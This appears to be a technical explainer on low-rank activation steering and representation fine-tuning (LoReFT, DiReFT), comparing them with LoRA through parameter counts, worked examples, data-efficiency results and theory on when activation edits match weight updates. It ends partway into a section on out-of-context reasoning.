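# Low-rank activation steering and representation fine-tuning of language models on small and large training sets

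## Editing a model's activations instead of its weights

Activation steering and representation fine-tuning adapt a language model after its main training by changing its activations, the vectors of numbers it computes anew for each text it processes. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that define it, but these methods leave the weights fixed. The simplest change is to add one fixed vector at one point in the model each time it runs. In representation fine-tuning (ReFT), the change depends on the activation itself and is learned from examples. Both methods require learning few numbers. For a model with eight billion weights, a single steering vector may hold 4,096 numbers.

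*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) classifies steering as a third kind of adaptation, alongside fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and prompting, which changes the input. Steering is attractive in practice because an operator can switch it off or change its strength without retraining the model. Whether such a small change can replace fine-tuning may well depend on how many training examples there are.

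### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. Each layer of the model (GPT-3 has 96) then adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. The vector's length d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

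A layer has two parts, an attention part and a feed-forward network (MLP), and both add their output to the stream. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified:

new h = old h + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model rescales h, multiplies it by another matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities.

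The vector h for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. An activation edit replaces h with h + δ at a chosen point and lets the remaining layers run as usual. This can work because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so δ stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

A layer's attention moves information between tokens, using several attention heads in parallel. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, gathers information from their residual streams and writes the result into the current token's stream. Each head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, which makes heads a natural place for small edits. Some methods give each head a gate, a number that switches the edit on or off for that head.

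### Directions, subspaces and rank

If an activation had only three numbers, it would be a point in a room, and the numbers would be its distances east, north and up. A direction is an arrow in that room, and it can point any way, such as north-east and slightly up. Combining two arrows that don't lie along the same line, in any amounts, can reach every point on one flat sheet, which is a two-dimensional subspace of the room.

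Rank counts the independent directions that a change can use. For example, a rule that moves every object in a room east by a distance equal to its height above the floor has rank 1, because it uses one measurement (height) and moves objects in one direction (east). A rank-2 rule uses two measurements and can move objects in any direction within a plane. An arbitrary linear rule for the room is a 3 by 3 matrix, which has nine numbers, while a rank-1 rule needs six, three for the measurement and three for the direction. The difference is much larger in 4,096 dimensions, where an arbitrary linear rule has about 16.8 million numbers and a rank-1 rule needs 8,192.

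A fixed steering vector is simpler still, because it takes no reading and moves every object the same distance the same way. Adila and Cooper, in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, write the fixed edit as δ = v and the linear, input-dependent edit as

δ = W₁W₂ᵀh + b

Here W₂ holds the r readings, W₁ holds the r arrows, and b is an offset that is the same for every input. LoReFT, the standard low-rank form of ReFT, is this kind of linear edit with some extra conditions on the matrices.

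Researchers speak of directions more often than single coordinates because nothing in the residual stream's design ties a concept to a particular coordinate. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a trained model's weights, step by step, to raise the probability of the desired outputs in a training set. This produces a new model as large as the original. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, each task takes another 350 gigabytes. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed low-rank adaptation as a substitute that needs less computation and storage. They hypothesized that although a weight matrix may use all its dimensions, the change that a new task requires has a low "intrinsic rank".

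LoRA therefore freezes the weight matrix W and learns a low-rank addition to it:

W becomes W + BA

A has r rows, so it maps the input to r numbers. Each number scales one of B's r columns, and the scaled columns are added to the output. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. After training, one can add BA to W and run the model at its original speed.

Full fine-tuning of a 4096 × 4096 weight matrix adjusts 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, or 1/256 as many. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses this rank with matrices of about this width. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can suffice on GPT-3, even where the full rank is 12,288. Using rank 4 on two of the attention matrices in each layer reduced the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

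An activation edit of rank 8 on a vector of length 4,096 also has about 65,536 trainable numbers, no fewer than a single LoRA pair. Activation editing can still train fewer numbers overall because it needs fewer edits than LoRA needs pairs. LoRA trains a pair for every weight matrix it adapts, and a layer has several, some of them much wider than the residual stream, while an activation edit can sit at one point in the layer. *LoRA Without Regret*, an experimental report published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives a count of about three million trainable numbers for rank-1 LoRA on all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B. Rank-1 edits after each of that model's 32 layers would have about 262,000 in total.

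Editing activations is nonetheless closely related to editing weights. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe an activation update as a rank-1 LoRA update restricted to a single direction. They place their own edits at the end of each layer and train 0.04% of the model's parameters.

### Steering vectors from mean differences

One can also obtain an activation edit with no training at all. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, use the common recipe, Contrastive Activation Addition. Each example is a prompt with two completions, one that shows the wanted behaviour and one that does not. The researcher runs the model on both, records the activation at the last token in a chosen layer, averages over each set and subtracts:

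v = mean activation (wanted) − mean activation (unwanted)

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as the topic of the prompts, and ideally leaves only the behaviour. At run time, the edit replaces h with h + λv, where λ sets the strength of the edit and a negative λ reverses its direction.

The recipe makes sense if concepts correspond to directions, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known illustration predates today's language models. In some word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the model to a mixing desk that sets sliders along thousands of directions for each input. In this analogy, steering means moving one of those sliders by hand.

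*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a linear direction, from a weak version, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For instance, models represent the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that turns out not to be linear can be counted among those it doesn't cover.

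Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset, and their examples support this. One set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished "my" stones from "yours" on the same board with 99% accuracy. For activation editing, this implies that a few directions may capture one task very well but miss most of another.

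Even where a good direction exists, a finite set of examples may not be enough to find it. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested six models on 38 datasets and measured steerability, the rate at which the preference for the wanted answer rises with λ. The best predictor they found was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of v divided by the total variance of the activations within the two sets. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76. In an artificial setting where they knew the true direction, the same ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely v aligned with it. They do not claim a causal link, but the most likely explanation is that steering works when the subtraction has found the right direction.

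The ratio also gives a rough idea of how many examples a steering vector needs. With n independent examples on each side, the expected squared error in v is the total variance divided by n. A behaviour with a ratio of 0.05 would need about 20 examples per side for the signal to equal the error, and 200 for it to be ten times as large. More data does not correct a biased dataset, though. If all the polite examples happen to be long, v will partly encode length however many there are. Another difficulty is superposition, in which a model represents more features than its activation space has dimensions. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* that features then overlap, so steering along one can shift others.

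Ostermann and colleagues trace steering back to image generators and to a "sentiment neuron" found in a language model in 2017. Fixing the value of that one unit pushed the generated text toward a chosen sentiment. In 2023, Activation Addition used the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and Contrastive Activation Addition averaged this difference over many pairs. In 2024, ReFT learned the edit through training instead of computing it by subtraction.

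### Training set size and consistency

An edit with few trainable parameters should need few training examples. A hundred examples barely constrain billions of weights, so many settings of those weights will fit the examples but fail on new ones. Restricting the change to a handful of directions rules out most of these bad settings, which helps as long as a good one remains.

The same restriction may hurt when examples are plentiful, because a small edit can lack the capacity to learn from all of them. Thinking Machines compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, using Llama and Qwen models and two large instruction and reasoning datasets. High-rank LoRA kept pace with full fine-tuning. Lower ranks kept pace initially but then fell behind, starting with the lowest, though their error continued to fall at a slower rate. Activation edits are often smaller than the LoRA updates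 in these experiments, so if capacity limits them, they should fall behind sooner.

Thinking Machines cite earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and put the information in typical training text at about 1 bit per token. On those figures, an edit with 65,536 numbers holds some 131,000 bits, enough to memorise around 650 answers of 200 tokens each, or 131,000 yes-or-no labels. The estimate is crude, since the 2-bit figure comes from synthetic data and a model can learn a task without memorising its examples. Still, 10,000 examples can take up much or little of an edit's capacity, depending on how much there is to learn from each.

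Performance also depends on which weights are trained, as well as how many. In the LoRA experiments, updates to the attention matrices did worse than updates to the MLP matrices even with about the same number of parameters, and attention-only LoRA also lagged on a small dataset.

In one comparison of steering methods, a low rank did not by itself let a method learn from fewer examples. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with at most 144 training examples per concept. On the larger model, mean-difference vectors kept a relatively large share of their full effect when only a few examples were available. ReFT-r1, a trained edit of rank 1, and LoRA both needed more data to approach their own full effects. A method can keep a large share of its full effect even if that effect is small. With all the data, on the smaller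 model, the mean-difference vector raised the expression of the target concept by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.08 for LoRA and 1.21 for LoReFT.

A method's consistency across training sets should be measured separately from its average performance. If one method scores between 79 and 81 when trained on five different samples of 50 examples, and another scores between 68 and 96 with an average of 82, the second is better on average, but someone with only one sample of 50 examples may reasonably prefer the first. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish sample efficiency, the share of the full-data improvement that a method reaches with fewer examples, from sample sensitivity, how much the improvement varies between training sets of the same size. Ostermann and colleagues likewise list data efficiency and reliability as separate criteria. Prompting, for example, needs almost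 no data, but its results vary with the wording of the prompt and the order of the examples.

Small samples differ more from one another than large ones do, so if a study trains each method only once on 50 examples, readers can't tell whether a good result came from fast learning or a lucky sample.

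## How a low-rank edit is defined and trained

LoReFT, the standard low-rank form of representation fine-tuning, grew out of the interchange intervention, a technique for finding out what a model's activations represent. A researcher runs the model on a base input and overwrites part of its activations with values from a run on a source input. If that part holds certain information, the output should change as though that information had changed in the base input.

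### Interchange interventions

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) explain the idea with a tiny network that computes whether two inputs, each 1 (true) or 0 (false), are both true. The network rotates the input pair by 20 degrees to produce a two-number activation, and outputs "true" if the numbers sum to more than 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) give the activation (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) give (0.60, 1.28).

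In this example, the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). Moving the first input's value from the source to the base should make both inputs true. But copying the first number of the source's activation into the base's activation gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the answer stays false. The swap fails because the rotation mixes the two inputs, so neither number represents the first input alone.

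Geiger and colleagues therefore rotate the activation, swap values in the rotated coordinates and rotate back, which they call a distributed interchange intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) generalises the rotation to any reversible translation. With a rotation, the whole procedure comes down to one line:

new h = h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh)

Here h is the base activation and s is the source activation. R has r rows of d numbers, and each row is a direction. Rh gives the position of the base along each direction, and Rs gives the position of the source. The difference, Rs − Rh, is the distance to move along each direction, and Rᵀ (R with its rows turned into columns) converts those distances back into a vector of length d. In the tiny network, the direction that holds the first input is R = (0.94, 0.34). The base has position 0 along it and the source has position 1, so the edit adds (0.94, 0.34)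 to (−0.34, 0.94). The result is (0.60, 1.28), whose entries sum to 1.88, so the network's answer becomes true.

In a real model nobody knows R in advance, so Geiger and colleagues learn it by gradient descent. They keep the model's weights fixed and adjust R until the swaps change the output as their hypothesis predicts. They tested this on a network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (equal or unequal). Swaps along the learned directions gave the predicted output up to 100% of the time, compared with at most 73% for swaps of groups of individual neurons.

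They also ran the search on untrained networks with random weights. When the hidden layer was far larger than the input, they found directions that controlled the output better than chance. A learned direction can therefore control a model without corresponding to anything the model has learned. This is a much bigger problem for interpreting a model than for changing its behaviour.

### LoReFT

An interchange intervention needs a source input, and a model that has yet to learn a task has no suitable source to copy from. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *ReFT*, replaced the source's position Rs with a learned function of the base activation itself, Wh + b. This gives LoReFT, short for low-rank linear subspace ReFT:

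new h = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

(They write the interchange intervention as b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb), with b for the base activation. In LoReFT, b is the offset.)

| Symbol | Size | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| h | d numbers | the activation before the edit |
| R | r × d | the r directions along which the edit can move h |
| Rh | r numbers | the current position of h along those directions |
| W | r × d | the weights that compute a new position from h |
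| b | r numbers | the offset, a constant part of the new position |
| Wh + b | r numbers | the new position |

Training adjusts R, W and b. The rows of R are orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others, so the edited activation's coordinates along the chosen directions are exactly Wh + b. If the rows were twice as long, the correction would be four times as large as it should be, because the formula uses R both to measure the distance and to make the move. Because the rows are perpendicular, moving along one direction doesn't change the position along the others. The edit also leaves the part of h outside the r directions unchanged.

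Wu and colleagues used this separation to combine two skills. They split a rank-8 edit into two groups of four directions, then trained one group on 1,000 English sentence openings with German endings and the other on 1,000 examples of following instructions. With both groups switched on, the model answered English questions in German, in the style of the instruction data. The researchers give sample answers but no scores, so it is hard to say how reliably this works.

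The subtraction of Rh removes the activation's old position before the edit puts in the new one. Two special cases show what this does:

- If W = R, the subtraction cancels Wh and leaves h + Rᵀb. This is an ordinary fixed steering vector.
- If W = 0, every activation ends up at the same position b along the chosen directions, wherever it started. With b = 0 as well, the edit deletes those directions from the activation.

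Neither the subtraction nor the orthonormal rows seem to matter much for accuracy. On four arithmetic tests with LLaMA-7B, full LoReFT averaged 42.6%. Wu and colleagues got 42.9% without the subtraction and 42.4% without the orthonormal rows, and these gaps are no larger than the variation between random seeds.

### A worked example

Suppose an activation has three numbers and the edit has rank 1, with

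R = (0.6, 0.8, 0), W = (0, 0.5, 0), b = 1

R has length 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. For the activation h = (2, 1, 0):

1. The current position is Rh = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.
2. The new position is Wh + b = 0.5 × 1 + 1 = 1.5.
3. The distance to move is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5.
4. The edit adds −0.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (−0.3, −0.4, 0), and the result is (1.7, 0.6, 0).

The activation (0, 0, 1) has position 0 along R, and its new position is 0 + 1 = 1. The edit therefore adds (0.6, 0.8, 0), which gives (0.6, 0.8, 1).

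These two activations move in opposite directions, which adding a fixed vector couldn't achieve. The edit still has rank 1 because every activation moves along the same line. The distance and sign of the move vary between activations. Here they depend on 1 − 0.6h₁ − 0.3h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the activation's first two numbers. If this expression is zero, the activation doesn't move. In a language model, the same mechanism lets one edit change activations a lot on some prompts and very little on others.

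### DiReFT and its likeness to LoRA

Wu and colleagues also define a simpler edit, DiReFT, which drops both the orthonormal rows and the subtraction:

new h = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

W₁ and W₂ are r × d matrices. Leaving them unconstrained is meant to save training time, because keeping R orthonormal takes extra computation and memory at each step.

DiReFT closely resembles LoRA. In the common notation of Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *PreFT*, both methods take the output of some part of the model and add a low-rank term to it. For LoRA, that part is a frozen weight matrix W₀ with input x:

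LoRA: W₀x + αBAx

where α is a fixed scaling number. For DiReFT, the part is the residual stream itself, where no weight matrix stands and the output equals the input. If W₀ were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the two formulas would match except for the offset b and the scaling.

LoReFT fits the same pattern. Collecting the terms in h gives

h + Rᵀ((W − R)h + b)

which is a DiReFT edit with W₂ = R and W₁ = W − R. In the worked example, W₁ is (−0.6, −0.3, 0). The conversion also works in the other direction, because one can always describe the directions in W₂ by orthonormal ones and adjust W and b to match. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, prove that LoReFT can produce every change to a single activation that has this low-rank form. At equal rank, then, LoReFT and DiReFT can make exactly the same edits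 to an activation, and any difference in their results has to come from training or from the settings.

LoRA always starts from the unaltered model, but LoReFT does so only if W = R and b = 0 initially. Li and colleagues point out that pyreft, the software Wu and colleagues released, starts from random values instead, so an untrained edit replaces part of each activation with something arbitrary. That part is small at low rank. For example, eight random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space hold on average 0.2% of an activation's squared length.

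### Choosing layers and token positions

Wu and colleagues define an intervention as a layer, a set of token positions, and a function that maps an activation to a new one. The function replaces that layer's activations at those positions only. A ReFT method is a set of such interventions, each with its own parameters, and no two of them may edit the same position in the same layer. The function need not be low-rank. For example, it can add a fixed steering vector to an activation or multiply the activation by a scaling vector.

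Wu and colleagues apply LoReFT and DiReFT only to the first p tokens of the prompt (the prefix) and its last s tokens (the suffix). With p = s = 2 and a prompt of 20 tokens, the edits apply to tokens 1, 2, 19 and 20. If the prompt is too short for the chosen p and s, the prefix and suffix each shrink to about half the prompt.

Edits to the prompt can still affect the whole answer through attention. In each layer, the model computes a key and a value for every token. The key helps determine how much later tokens draw on that token, and the value is what they take from it. The model stores the keys and values instead of recomputing them. An edit to a prompt token changes its keys and values in all the layers above, so every generated token draws on the changed versions.

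Wu and colleagues found that editing a single token always did worse than editing several, but editing too many could slow learning. Raising the rank did not always help. They suggest starting with all layers and a low rank, such as 4, then removing layers if the edit needs to be smaller.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, compared positions more systematically, though with a fixed steering vector in one layer instead of a low-rank edit. They trained vectors for ten concepts on each of three models, with 72 examples per concept, and scored the outputs from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, were:

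| Tokens edited | Overall score |
|---|---|
| First 4 of the prompt | 0.94 |
| Last 4 of the prompt | 1.08 |
| First 2 and last 2 | 1.16 |
| First 4 and last 4 | 1.13 |
| Whole prompt | 0.88 |
| Whole prompt and all generated tokens | 0.93 |

Editing the whole prompt expressed the concept most strongly but made the rest of the answer worse. Editing two tokens at each end also scored best on the two smaller models. Each score is the best from a grid of settings and is based on only ten concepts, so the gap between four and eight tokens means little. The advantage of editing both ends rather than one is more convincing for the two larger models than for the smallest, where editing four suffix tokens scored almost as high (0.69 against 0.70).

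The chosen positions in a layer can all share one edit, with the same R, W and b, in which case the parameters are tied. If the parameters are untied, the formal definition gives each position its own edit, but the parameter counts that Wu and colleagues report match one edit for the prefix and one for the suffix. Tying these two edits halves the number of parameters, and they found that it can also improve results.

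### Training

Each training example consists of a prompt and the answer the model should give. The model runs on both with the edits in place, and the loss measures how improbable it finds each token of the answer:

loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | prompt, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The training loss is the usual next-token loss of language models, but counts only the answer's tokens. At each step the model receives the correct earlier tokens rather than ones it generated. If an answer has three tokens and the edited model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is the sum of their negative natural logarithms, 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. As the probabilities rise, the loss falls towards zero.

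An optimiser then computes how a small change in each number in R, W and b would alter the loss, and adjusts each one slightly to reduce it. This calculation must pass back through the frozen layers above the edit, so training still involves running most of the model even though only the edit changes. In one run, Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on 1,000 examples in 18 minutes on a single graphics processor.

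For classification with smaller models such as RoBERTa, they add a small network, the classification head, which turns the final activation of the first token into a probability for each class. They train this head along with the edits but don't count its parameters, so the published percentages for these tasks cover only some of the trained parameters.

### The number of trainable parameters

R and W each hold r × d numbers and b holds r, so one LoReFT edit has

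2rd + r

trainable numbers. DiReFT has the same count, with W₁ and W₂ in place of W and R. *EasySteer* (2025), which describes software for steering models, also gives this formula.

At rank 8 and width 4,096, each edit has 32,768 + 32,768 + 8 = 65,544 numbers, so one edit in each of 32 layers gives a total of 2,097,408. That is 0.031% of LLaMA-7B's roughly 6.7 billion weights, the same figure that Wu and colleagues report. The LoRA runs in their comparison trained 0.826%, about 27 times as many. The LoReFT edits take about 4 megabytes to store at two bytes per number.

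Methods compared at an equal parameter count can still differ in rank, in the layers they edit, and in whether the prefix and suffix share an edit. For DiReFT, Wu and colleagues chose rank 16 in eight layers, with separate edits for the prefix and the suffix. That makes 16 edits of 131,088 parameters each, again 2,097,408 in total.

The formula slightly overcounts LoReFT's independent parameters. Requiring R to have orthonormal rows fixes r(r + 1)/2 of its numbers, and rotating the rows of R together with W and b changes the numbers without changing the edit. After subtracting for both, Li and colleagues get r(2d + 1 − r) independent numbers. For rank 8 and width 4,096, this is 65,480 instead of 65,544, which makes no practical difference.

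### The cost of running an edited model

Unlike a LoRA update, a LoReFT edit can't be merged into the model's weights, because it applies only to some tokens, while a weight matrix acts on all tokens in the same way. Even an edit at every position would generally have no suitable weight matrix to merge into, because the residual stream between layers passes directly to everything that follows. Li and colleagues know of no way to merge LoReFT's edit there.

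However, the edit adds little arithmetic. Once W − R has been computed, a rank-8 edit takes about 65,000 multiplications per edited token per layer. Editing all 32 layers takes about 2 million multiplications per edited token, compared with several billion for the model itself. The number of edited tokens is fixed, so the total does not grow with the length of the prompt, and generated tokens add nothing to it. Wu and colleagues measured a delay of about 0.05 seconds when generating 256 tokens with rank-8 edits to the last prompt token in ten layers.

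Editing only the prompt can be faster than LoRA when one server handles many users, each with a personal adaptation. The server can't merge the users' LoRA updates into one copy of the model, so it has to apply them separately. Arithmetic is the bottleneck while the model processes a prompt, because it handles many tokens at once. When it generates an answer, it handles one token at a time for each user, and the bottleneck becomes loading data from memory. Separate updates increase the amount of data to load at every step. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues avoided this by applying each user's edit to the whole prompt and then discarding it. With 512 adaptations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, prompt-only DiReFT generated 1.9 times as many tokens per second as ordinary LoRA. Most of this gain comes from the restriction to the prompt, since LoRA with the same restriction reached 1.87 times.

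Restricting updates to the prompt may reduce accuracy somewhat. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on a general instruction dataset, both with prompt-only updates and with updates at every token. They found no statistically significant difference on later tests (p = 0.083), but on the 8-billion-parameter model the prompt-only version scored lower in seven of eight comparisons. In reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, it scored two percentage points lower on average, a statistically significant difference.

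To test whether an edit to the prompt loses its influence as the answer grows longer, Lanpouthakoun and colleagues asked for texts of set lengths, some many thousands of tokens long. Prompt-only LoRA kept to the requested length as well as ordinary LoRA did. With prompt-only DiReFT, the model did not drift back to its original behaviour either, but on most of the longer requests it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. The cause is unknown, but DiReFT at every token did not have this problem.

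## Theory: what a low-rank edit can express and how much data it should need

An activation edit and a weight update both work by changing the vectors that later layers receive, so an edit can replace a weight update whenever it produces the same changes. For a fixed steering vector, the equivalent weight update is easy to find. A linear layer computes Wx + b, and adding v to its output gives Wx + (b + v), the same result as adding v to the layer's constant term. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write the common methods in one form:

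new output = (W + ΔW)x + (b + Δb)

Fine-tuning can change both W and b, standard LoRA changes only W, and a steering vector changes only b.

A low-rank edit can have the effect of changing both. Suppose it changes h to h + Sh + b, where S has rank r, and the next weight matrix is M. Then

M(h + Sh + b) = (M + MS)h + Mb

The edit has the same effect as adding MS, which has rank at most r, to M and adding the constant Mb to M's output. In a real model the match is approximate, because layers usually rescale the stream to a standard size before multiplying it by a matrix.

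*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) proves a version of this result for edits along learned features. It concludes that LoRA's known guarantees carry over, so that above a certain rank an edit could reproduce a target model exactly. That conclusion seems too strong, because LoRA can choose a separate update for every matrix, while an activation edit gives each matrix M that uses the edited stream the update MS, with the same S for all of them. Some target models that LoRA can reproduce may need updates that don't share an S.

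### Matching an update to the feed-forward network

It is harder to start from a given weight update and find an edit that reproduces it. Adila and colleagues work through this for the gated MLP that most current language models use:

MLP(h) = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

W_g and W_u each map h to a longer vector. The fixed nonlinear function φ acts on each entry of W_g h, ⊙ multiplies the result by W_u h entry by entry, and W_d maps the product m back to length d.

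Adila and colleagues compare a small change in the weights with a small change in h. They keep only the terms proportional to the change, which is a first-order approximation: over a short enough stretch, any smooth curve is nearly straight. Changing the weights changes the MLP's output by about

ΔW_d m + W_d[p ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + q ⊙ (ΔW_u h)]

and adding Δh to the MLP's input changes it by about

W_d[p ⊙ (W_g Δh) + q ⊙ (W_u Δh)]

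The vectors p and q depend on h and are the same in both formulas.

The bracketed parts agree if W_g Δh = ΔW_g h and W_u Δh = ΔW_u h, but the same Δh has to satisfy both equations. The remaining term, ΔW_d m, has no counterpart in the second formula. For any one token, some other Δh may still give the right output. However, p and q vary between tokens, so the Δh that works also varies in a complicated way, and a low-rank linear rule will rarely produce the right Δh for every token.

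An edit after the MLP avoids this problem because it can add the missing difference directly. Adila and Cooper show that a LoReFT edit to the MLP's output has the same effect as adding Rᵀ(W − R)W_d to W_d and the constant Rᵀb to the output. The edit can therefore reproduce an update to W_d that stays within the r directions in R and depends on m only through W_d m. It matches updates to W_g and W_u only to the extent that their effect is a linear function of the MLP's output.

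### Editing after the skip connection

A layer's output is the sum of its input, which a skip connection carries forward, and the outputs of its attention and MLP parts. Adila and colleagues recommend editing this sum instead of the MLP output alone, because the vector δ that the edit adds can then depend on the layer's input and the attention output as well as the MLP output. An edit before the sum can use only the MLP output. If W_d were zero, for example, the MLP would output zero for every token, so an edit before the sum could add only a constant, while an edit after it could still vary from token to token. A fixed steering vector has the same effect in either place, because adding the same δ to the MLP output or to the sum gives the same residual stream.

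Adila and colleagues report that the MLP output was 40–70% as long as the layer output in a Llama model on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. They infer that an edit to the MLP output covers at most 70% of what fine-tuning changes. But the ratio of these lengths does not measure fine-tuning's changes, so the true coverage could be higher or lower.

The end of the layer has one drawback: the MLP output arrives there mixed with everything else, and a linear edit can't always separate it again. Adila and colleagues derive the smallest relative error with which a linear edit to the sum can copy a linear edit to the MLP output:

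error = Σ wᵢ sin²θᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of the original edit's squared size in its i-th component. The angle θᵢ measures how far that component's values across the tokens are from the closest values a linear function of the sum can produce. For a rank-1 edit, an angle of 10° gives a 3% error and 30° gives 25%. The copy never needs a higher rank than the original. Editing the sum is therefore usually more expressive, though it can't reproduce every edit to the MLP output.

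This argument also supports the released version of ReFT. The standard example in Wu and colleagues' software edits the output of the whole layer, although Adila and Cooper describe ReFT as an edit to the MLP's output. Adila and colleagues also acknowledge that their own method combines editing the whole layer's output with editing every layer, so its accuracy does not show how much the choice of position contributes.

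### Where the equivalence fails

The skip connection limits weight updates as well as edits. Adila and colleagues illustrate this with a layer that outputs x + F(x), where F(x) equals x for positive x and zero otherwise. In one dimension, the output has slope 1 for negative x and slope 2 for positive x. A weight update that rescales F can't change the slope for negative x, because F is zero there. A linear edit to the layer's output rescales both slopes by the same factor.

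| Change to the layer | Slope for negative x | Slope for positive x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| Weight update that rescales F | 1 | any |
| Linear edit to the output | any | twice the slope for negative x |
| Both | almost any | almost any |

In higher dimensions, an edit can treat x and F(x) separately if they lie in different subspaces, but where those subspaces overlap, doing so requires combining the two methods.

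Training a weight update and an edit together does not automatically bring this benefit. Adila and colleagues show that the two tend to learn the same directions early in training. Forcing their outputs into perpendicular subspaces raised accuracy in seven of nine comparisons, usually by less than one percentage point.

The equivalence can also fail because a low-rank edit is linear. Adila and Cooper computed the exact differences between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. These differences lay close to a low-dimensional subspace, and adding them to the original activations reproduces the fine-tuned model by construction. But when the differences were replaced with the best linear approximation computed from h, the model's output probabilities were no closer to the fine-tuned model's than ReFT's were, and often slightly further away.

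The shifts can lie along a few directions while the distance along each one depends nonlinearly on h. A linear edit may still work in that case, because training an edit directly minimises the error in the model's answers, whereas the best linear approximation minimises the error in the activations. Adila and colleagues found that trained linear edits did about as well as nonlinear ones on WinoGrande with Qwen3 models of 1.7 billion parameters and above.

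A first-order argument holds only for small changes. Xu and colleagues tested this by scaling weight updates, LoRA updates and steering vectors up and down in two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters. The models' preference for the target concept at first grew roughly in proportion to the scale, then levelled off. Their ability to give coherent, relevant answers was highest near a scale of zero and fell in either direction. All three methods gave similar curves, so editing activations had no particular disadvantage compared with editing weights in these tests.

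### Updates to attention

*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning*, a 2026 analysis, extends the comparison to attention. It uses linear attention, a simplified form in which the weight on each earlier token is the product of a query and a key, without the usual normalisation. The output for token t is

Σₛ (qₜ · kₛ) W_O W_V xₛ

where the query qₜ = W_Q xₜ and the keys kₛ = W_K xₛ determine how much each earlier token counts. W_V and W_O turn the chosen tokens into a vector for the residual stream.

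Suppose a rank-1 update adds uaᵀ to W_V. The output then shifts by

W_O u × Σₛ (qₜ · kₛ)(aᵀxₛ)

The sum is a single number, so every shift lies along the direction W_O u, whatever the text. An update to W_O likewise gives shifts along u. The size of the shift still varies between tokens, so both updates are rank-1 edits rather than fixed steering vectors.

Adding uaᵀ to W_Q instead shifts the output by

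(aᵀxₜ) Σₛ (u · kₛ) W_O W_V xₛ

An update to the query or key weights changes the attention output by a mixture of vectors from the earlier tokens, and the direction of this change varies with the text. If the update increases attention to a name, the output moves toward whatever the model stores for that name. No single direction can reproduce such changes for all texts, although one may come close when the texts are similar.

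In experiments, value and output updates gave exactly rank-1 shifts. Query and key updates gave less concentrated shifts and needed larger weight changes for a comparable effect on behaviour. When training could change all the attention matrices, the query and key updates still contributed meaningfully. The value part of the proof should also hold within one layer of ordinary attention, because W_V doesn't affect the attention weights there. Later layers can still raise the rank of the shift.

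### Turning a weight update into a steering vector

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn from facts scattered through their training data and then act on the implications. In many published cases, LoRA fine-tuning had essentially added a constant steering vector that pushed the model toward a general concept.

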